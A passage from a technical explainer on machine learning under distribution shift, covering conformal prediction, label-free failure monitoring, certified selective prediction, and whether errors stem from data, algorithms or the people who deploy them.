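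Their algorithm is fast only when the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows why some such assumption is probably necessary. Without one, anyone can convert an efficient TDS algorithm into an efficient PQ algorithm. For linear rules, either algorithm would also provide a way to learn DNF formulas efficiently. These formulas are lists of alternative combinations of features, and learning them efficiently had been an open problem for decades when the paper appeared in May 2026.

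Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when the training data leave out part of the population, as with face classifiers trained mostly on images of light-skinned people. Such a system would avoid mistakes about dark-skinned people by refusing to serve them, and collecting more diverse data would be better.

### Conformal prediction

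A classifier can also output several answers when its prediction is uncertain. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns any classifier's output into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose a hospital wants the right diagnosis to be in the set 80% of the time. It takes nine labelled scans that the classifier has not seen and gives each a score, 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct diagnosis. In increasing order, the scores are

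0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90.

The threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. For a new scan, the set includes every diagnosis that would score at most 0.60, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 40%. A scan with a 90% probability of a tumour gets the set {tumour}, and one with a 45% probability gets {tumour, clear}.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the other nine, its true score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, though a bad classifier produces larger sets. The cases also don't have to be independent, as long as they are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the ten cases would not change the probability of any outcome.

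*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) gives a simple example of how coverage can fail without exchangeability. If every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set never contains the right answer.

Even with exchangeability, the coverage guarantee holds only on average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a method can reach 90% coverage by covering the familiar cases and always failing on the rest. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct label for every fixed scan and for no portable scan. If 90% of the scans are fixed and 10% are portable, coverage is 90%. If the mix then shifts to half and half, coverage falls to 50%.

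That is the worst this change can do, because under covariate shift coverage falls by at most the total variation distance, here 0.4, apart from a small correction for sample size. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, derives this limit and reports that actual coverage stayed well above the minimum it implies, even when the model moved from school mathematics problems to much harder science questions. Results were worse in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), where prediction sets from kidney disease models were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time but did so only 22 to 25% of the time on records from another source. For two of the models, nearly every set held a single diagnosis, so the answers looked precise but were wrong for about three patients in four.

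### Conformal prediction under shift

Three extensions keep part of the promise when the distribution changes. The weighted version, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies importance weights to the old scores. Under covariate shift with exactly known weights, it restores the full coverage, but the sets can become useless. In the earlier example of blood readings that had become more spread out, a patient with a reading of 140 had a weight of 57. If the weights of 500 old patients add up to 500, the new patient's share of the total is

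57 / (500 + 57) = 10.2%.

With a target of 90%, the method must then list every diagnosis, because no score from the old patients is high enough to serve as a threshold.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that these weights require knowing the distributions, and that without this knowledge the weights cannot depend on the data. In 2023 Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues analysed such fixed weights, which might favour the most recent patients. Coverage can then fall below the target by at most an amount that depends on how much the heavily weighted cases differ from the new one. Computing that amount requires an assumption about how fast the data change.

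The adaptive version, from Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès in 2021, adjusts its target after each prediction. If the hospital wants 90% coverage and uses a step of 0.01, the method raises its internal target by 0.9 percentage points after each miss and lowers it by 0.1 after each success. For any sequence of data, the overall share of misses is guaranteed to be within 9.1 points of 10% after 1,000 patients, and within 0.9 points after 10,000. But the method must be given the correct diagnosis after every prediction, and the guarantee applies to the sequence as a whole, so very large sets later can offset a run of misses during an outbreak.

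If the hospital has no new labels, it can let the classifier label the new scans itself and recalibrate on the result. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves a lower bound on coverage for a version of this method, provided the inputs typical of each answer have shifted by only a limited amount. On three standard image collections, this version recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger sets.

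### Monitoring without labels

Most hospitals will keep using an ordinary classifier and want a warning when it stops working. Comparing old and new inputs produces many false alarms because many changes are harmless. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a three-step method that monitors disagreement instead.

During training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible outputs for each scan, so the program can draw many slightly different versions of the classifier's answers. During calibration, it repeatedly draws batches of held-back old scans and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main classifier on each batch. In use, it computes the same rate for each batch of new scans and raises an alarm if that rate is higher than, say, 95% of those from calibration.

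Suppose that in 95% of old batches of 100 scans, the version that disagrees most with the classifier does so on fewer than eight scans. If the highest count in a new batch is 15, D3M raises an alarm. The versions all learned from the same data, so they should agree on familiar scans and differ more on unfamiliar ones. Rejectron uses a similar idea, but D3M doesn't need the training data once the classifier is in use, which matters when privacy rules restrict access to patient records. If nothing has changed, about one batch in twenty will cause a false alarm, or two to three a year with weekly checks.

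Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart disease records, two image collections and hospital records used to predict deaths within 14 days. It detected harmful changes about as well as competing methods and raised few false alarms when changes were harmless. Their proof that D3M detects harmful changes relies on assumptions about the shift and the correct labels.

Like any monitor that looks only at inputs and predictions, D3M cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as a wider definition of "tumour". It also fails if all the versions confidently make the same mistake.

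### Certified answers after a shift

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well repairs and monitors work when someone controls the shift. It used selective predictors, which answer only when a confidence score is high enough. Precision is the share of those answers that are right. A selective predictor receives a certificate if a fresh labelled sample shows, with a stated probability, that its precision is above a target.

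A good predictor may still fail to earn a certificate if the sample is too small. With an accuracy target of 90%, a true error of 5% and a 5% risk of wrongly certifying, a sample needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of success. If the hospital wants separate certificates for 50 groups of patients, it needs 450 answered cases in each group. If the true error is 9%, which still meets the target, it needs 13,407 in each group.

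The tests of distribution shift used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, such as questions about a bank balance. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the assistant's categories. These made up 6.25% of the data used for certification. When Priye and colleagues raised the share to 30%, the old predictor's precision fell to 75.3%, below the target of 90%.

They then tried several repairs. They also simulated a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and answer, by turning some of the confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests alone:

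| Change | Repair | Precision | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Importance weights, exactly known | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Importance weights, estimated | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| P(Y\|X), 5% severity | New certificate from fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| P(Y\|X), 10% severity | New certificate from fresh labels | No certificate | 0% |

The predictor met its target again with exact weights, but left more than half of the requests unanswered. Most companies would have only estimated weights, and with those it answered more requests but missed the target. Weights cannot correct for the change in P(Y|X). Fresh labels did help, but at 5% severity the predictor answered only about half as many requests as before the change.

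Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that obtained the correct answer for 5% of requests. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change in P(Y|X) in only 11.3% of cases. Small changes are hard to catch because, by Hoeffding's inequality, it takes roughly 2,950 labelled cases to estimate an error rate to within 2.5 percentage points. At one label for every 20 requests, collecting that many takes about 59,000 requests. Repeated checking slows detection further, because each check needs stronger evidence to keep false alarms rare.

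These shifts were artificial and came from one collection of requests, so the percentages will differ elsewhere, but a small change will still be hard to detect from a few thousand labels.

### Why every repair has a price

The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation show that the same data can fit two possible worlds in which a new scan has opposite diagnoses. For such a scan, the hospital can refuse to answer, list both diagnoses, ask a radiologist, or assume that one of the worlds does not occur. A better algorithm can reduce the number of such scans, but it cannot supply the information missing from the data.

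These options burden different people. In the Thai eye clinics, patients whose images the program rejected had to make another trip. A program that lists two possible diagnoses leaves the doctor to choose between them, which the doctor may have bought the program to avoid. Fresh labels take up radiologists' time, and some arrive too late to help, as when the program predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks.

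An assumption looks cheaper because nobody pays for it until it fails. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, call their assumptions "the price of certifiability". Their certificate bounds the new error by

old error + ρ · L,

where ρ is a limit on how far the inputs have moved on average, and L is a limit on how quickly the loss can change as an input moves. If ρ is 0.1 and L is 0.5, the error rises by at most 5 percentage points. A program can compute a safe value of L from the network's weights, though it may be far too high. The hospital must choose or estimate ρ, and the bound also assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. If it has, the certificate is invalid even when ρ is zero.

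## Is the input or the algorithm to blame?

When a system with a guarantee fails, its developers can defend the algorithm in five steps:

1. The theorem is valid.
2. The system made more errors than the theorem allows.
3. So at least one of the theorem's assumptions was false.
4. The assumptions describe the inputs.
5. So the inputs are at fault and the algorithm is not.

If a system breaks a learning guarantee, we can infer that an assumption was false, apart from the small risk of failure that every guarantee allows. But many systems disappoint without breaking a guarantee. The agnostic guarantee is only relative to the best rule in the class, and even that rule may be useless to patients.

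Only some of the assumptions are about the inputs alone. Independence, correct labels and an unchanging distribution are facts about the data. Whether the model class contains the true rule depends on both the data and the class, so a developer can make this assumption true by changing the class. Mansour and colleagues fixed the failure on Long and Servedio's four points by replacing linear rules with decision trees. Gopalan and colleagues found that preference training can make a language model worse, even with unlimited clean data, if the model cannot represent the true rewards.

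In his review of misspecified models, Jewson stays "agnostic about whether it is the data or the model" that causes the mismatch. He notes that statisticians usually treat outliers as bad data, but the model may instead lack a component. For example, an inherited condition raises blood readings to about 200 in 2% of patients. A statistician can remove the mismatch by deleting those readings or by adding a second bell curve to the model, but only the second bell curve keeps these patients in the analysis.

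### Changing the data and the method separately

OpenAI's image model CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set, while most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12. CLIP differed from those networks in several ways. It was trained on far more pictures, from different sources, and it learned from captions instead of class labels. It also used a contrastive loss, which rewards a network for matching each picture with its own caption and not with others. During testing, it received the class names as short text prompts.

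Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They compared each model with ordinary ImageNet networks that had the same accuracy on the original test. If those networks typically fall from 76% to 64% on the new pictures and the model falls only to 70%, the model's "effective robustness" is 6 points, the difference between 70% and 64%.

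One experiment tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. It used 463,622 ImageNet training photographs whose original titles, descriptions and tags had been recovered. Some networks were trained on the photographs with this text, and others on the same photographs with their class labels. The two kinds were about equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP.

They also ran the opposite test on a collection of 15 million photographs from Flickr, on which CLIP's method does produce robust models. They trained a network on the photographs alone, then taught it class names from the 1.7 million photographs whose captions mentioned exactly one class. This network used no language model, but it scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP's method on the same collection.

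Prompts and contrastive losses made little difference to robustness either. Earlier studies had shown that training on a smaller random sample of the same data lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the number of pictures did not explain the robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training pictures was almost the only cause.

This is strong evidence, because robustness stayed low when only the method changed and stayed high when only the pictures were kept. But it is limited, because the best network trained on the recovered captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, far below the full CLIP, and swapping one collection for another does not show which property of the pictures matters. The method also contributed indirectly, as Fang and colleagues point out, because learning from captions let OpenAI use varied pictures that nobody had sorted into classes.

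In a 2021 talk, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a broader case for working on data. In one project, a program for finding defects in steel sheets was initially 76.2% accurate. Work on the model added nothing, while work on the data, such as making the labels consistent, added 16.9 points. In two other inspection projects, better data added about 3 points and 0.4 points, while better models added almost nothing. Ng's company sells inspection software, and he did not show how hard each team had tried. The examples also show where the next improvement was easiest, not what caused the errors. Ng's teams started from network designs that other researchers had spent years improving.

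### Same data, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) held the data fixed instead. They trained the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

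D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good test scores. They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early cases grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D.

Early case counts reveal this rate but not β and D separately. With a growth rate of 0.2, for example, both of these epidemics fit:

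| Days infectious (D) | Infections per person per day (β) | Early growth rate | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.5% of the population |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 48% of the population |

Even with exact case counts and a correct model, the algorithm can produce either of two forecasts, depending on where it starts its search. Better data, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious, would help, but so would an algorithm that reported both forecasts.

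The same thing happened with ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease. They performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. That test had only 287 images, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions did about equally well, but they differed in how closely their gender associations for various jobs matched the real share of women in those jobs, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

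Pixelated pictures and new cameras are distribution shifts, so the false assumption still concerns the inputs. But all 50 image networks faced the same shift, so the shift cannot explain why some did better than others. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this variation with cases where the training data contain a misleading clue, such as the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Any accurate model would learn to use the ink, so identically trained models should all fail in the same way.

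However, the seed explains only a small part of the total loss. Accuracy on pixelated pictures fell by 56 points on average, while the networks differed by only a few points. Changing the seed produces only some of the predictors that fit the data, so other design choices might matter more.

### The argument between LeCun and Gebru

In June 2020 people on Twitter shared a picture made by PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns blurred faces into sharp ones. Given a blurred picture of Barack Obama, it had produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the network behind PULSE had learned mostly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

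Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She said many scholars had already tried to explain this and pointed to a tutorial she had given with Emily Denton. LeCun replied that he was not attributing all such harms to dataset bias. He wrote that in this particular case "the bias clearly comes from the data", and he listed other possible sources of bias, including the model's architecture, its objective and how people use it.

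LeCun was probably right that different training pictures would have changed the faces, but that would show only that the data are one cause. Suppose a simplified program finds the sharp faces that match a blurred one, and its training data make 70% of them white. With the same data, the program will return a white face for that picture 100% of the time if it always picks the most likely kind of face, but only 70% of the time if it draws one at random. It could also show several faces, so that the user can see that the blurred picture matches more than one.

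Gebru's objection also went beyond the cause of one picture. Harm depends on what a company decides to build, whom it tests the product on and who can object. None of these is a property of a dataset. A face recognition program trained on perfectly balanced data can still do harm if the police use it to pick out protesters.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in a 2021 article that data alone is not to blame, because design choices can amplify the bias already in datasets. She and her colleagues had found that removing most of a network's weights, a common way to make it smaller and faster, can leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged while errors rise sharply on rare kinds of pictures. Techniques that protect the privacy of training data can have a similar effect, because they limit how much a network learns from any one example, and rare cases have few examples.

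An average can easily hide such damage. The better classifier in the blood test example errs on 3% of typical patients and 10% of those with the inherited condition, or 3.14% overall. If compression raises the error in the small group to 40%, the overall error becomes

0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 40% = 3.74%.

The engineer who accepts a loss of 0.6 points for a faster program has quadrupled the errors in that group. Hooker also argued that calling bias a data problem lets model designers leave it to someone else. Collecting balanced data is often difficult, especially when records do not show which group a person belongs to, so changing the algorithm may be more practical.

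### Errors from error-free text

Language models can learn false statements from their training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some models will produce falsehoods even if the text contains none. Their theorem concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet been trained as assistants.

A base model gives every possible statement a probability. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They grade this classifier on an even mix of training text, all of it valid, and errors drawn at random from E. The theorem is

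(model's error rate) ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − k.

Here k measures miscalibration, the difference between how often accepted statements occur in the training text and how often the model generates them.

In the proof, twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects. The model assigns each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the chance that the model generates one of them. The share of valid text rejected is at most the chance that the model generates a rejected statement, plus k. Some rejected statements are errors. The rest are valid, but each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

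The classifier has to do badly on birthdays because no pattern connects people to dates. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and if a birthday never appeared in the training text, the classifier can't tell the right date from the others. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of how often new facts would turn up in further text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a correction for sample size, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million.

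The birthday result assumes that facts are random and independent, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that k is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes k small, because if it were large, just scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its score.

A model class that is too simple also causes errors, whatever the training text. A trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from the two before it. It cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence to be one of those two words. If the two cases are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

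The errors in the birthday result come from gaps in the text combined with an objective that rewards imitating it. The gaps alone don't make the errors inevitable, because a program could avoid them by answering from a small database and otherwise responding "I don't know". Such a program would be badly calibrated, because it would not imitate the text. Kalai and colleagues agree, and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

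*Innovation* (2026) points out a weakness in an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. That version defines a fact as anything that can occur in the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by letting E contain only falsehoods, but it still treats every error as equally bad.

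Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for doing so. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2, compared with 0 for "I don't know". If a wrong answer cost 9 points, the same guess would score

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 9 = −7.

They propose stating such penalties in the tests' instructions. If they are right, some of the blame belongs to test writers, who chose neither the training text nor the algorithm.

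### Patterns that data and network produce together

In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested that some failures come from the data and the network together. He was writing about adversarial examples, which are barely altered pictures that image networks misclassify. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had trained a network only on such pictures, with labels that looked wrong to people, and it still classified ordinary photographs well. The tiny details must therefore carry some real information, although many researchers had assumed that networks were reacting to meaningless noise.

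Buckner argued that such details might be artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. Lens flare, for example, needs both a bright light and a lens. In mathematics, the Gibbs phenomenon occurs when we approximate a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. The curve overshoots the jump by about 9% of its height, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot helps us locate the jump but misleads us about the height of the signal next to it.

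If Buckner is right, deleting the offending data could throw away useful information, and trusting the network could spread errors. Researchers would first need to know how each pattern arises. Engineers traced the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated pictures, for example, to particular design settings and learned to reduce them. Researchers don't yet know whether the details in adversarial examples are artefacts of this kind.

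### Dividing a drop in performance among causes

When several things go wrong at once, how much each contributed depends on the comparison used. Suppose a hospital's classifier errs on 2% of scans from its fixed scanner and 12% of scans from its portable one. With 90% of scans coming from the fixed scanner, the overall error is 3%. A year later, half the scans are portable, and the error on those has risen to 22% because doctors have changed their definition of a tumour for those patients. The overall error is now 12%, a rise of 9 percentage points.

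Changing only the mix would have raised the error from 3% to 7%, which leaves 5 points for the new definition. But changing only the definition would have raised it from 3% to 4%, which leaves 8 points for the mix. Published methods divide the same 9 points differently:

| Comparison | Points due to the mix | Points due to the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Change the definition first | 8.0 | 1.0 |
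| Average of both orders | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Compare definitions on a shared mix | 6.9 | 2.1 |

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first changes the mix, then looks for groups of patients in which the loss is especially large. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. The rule averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could occur.

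*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) measures the effect of a new definition on a mix that favours inputs common in both settings. If p and q are the old and new shares of a kind of scan, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q), which here gives 79% fixed scans and 21% portable ones. This avoids guessing how the old definition would have applied to scans that did not exist before. Other shared mixes are possible, but in the paper's tests the choice made little difference to the conclusions.

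In one of those tests, Cai and colleagues trained a program on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They attributed 0.8 points of the drop to groups that were already hard to predict in West Virginia and more common in Maryland, 1.4 points to groups that were rare in West Virginia, and 6.3 points to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. (The parts add up to slightly less than 9 because of rounding.)

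The researchers knew why the relation had changed, because they had left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. When they added education and retrained the program on West Virginia alone, it was 70% accurate in Maryland. The 6.3 points could be attributed either to a difference between the states or to a designer's choice of inputs.

The training method can change the answer too. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify the same satellite images. Both lost about 7 points under the same shift, to newer images from a different mix of regions. The researchers measured the shift using the features each network had learned. For the network with ordinary training, the whole loss came from a change in the mix of features. The other network had learned features that look alike in old and new images, and most of its loss came from a changed relation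 between features and labels.

Part of a drop in accuracy may also be unavoidable. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) uses simulated patients to compare a predictor trained in the old setting with the best possible predictor for the new one. Even the best predictor's accuracy falls when the new patients are harder to diagnose. If the best possible error in the example with two scanners had risen from 3% to 8%, a perfect repair could recover only 4 of the 9 points lost.

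All of these methods hold the trained model fixed, so they attribute the whole drop to changes in the data. D'Amour and colleagues held the data fixed, so every difference they found came from training. To compare the two influences, an experiment has to vary both, as Fang and colleagues did. Even then, the result applies only to the datasets and methods they tried.

### Who should have checked?

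Suppose everyone agrees that the false assumption was about the inputs. The classifier had learned only from fixed scanners, and the hospital bought a portable one. Someone still chose to rely on the scans staying the same. The company that sold the classifier knew which scanners its training data came from, and the hospital knew what it had bought. If neither told the other, either could have prevented the errors by doing so, and the change in inputs doesn't settle which of them is to blame.

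The developers could also have built in a check that rejects scans from an unfamiliar machine. Leaving it out was a design decision, so the algorithm is partly to blame even though the false assumption was about the data. The developers are less to blame if doctors change their definition of a tumour without telling them, because a check on unlabelled scans could not detect the change.

The deployed systems that failed also involved decisions by people. Epic, for example, chose how to define sepsis when it tested its program, and each hospital chose whether to test the program on its own patients. A purchase contract could settle such duties in advance, for example by listing the scanners in the training data and requiring the hospital to have radiologists label 1,000 scans from any new machine before using the classifier on that machine's scans.
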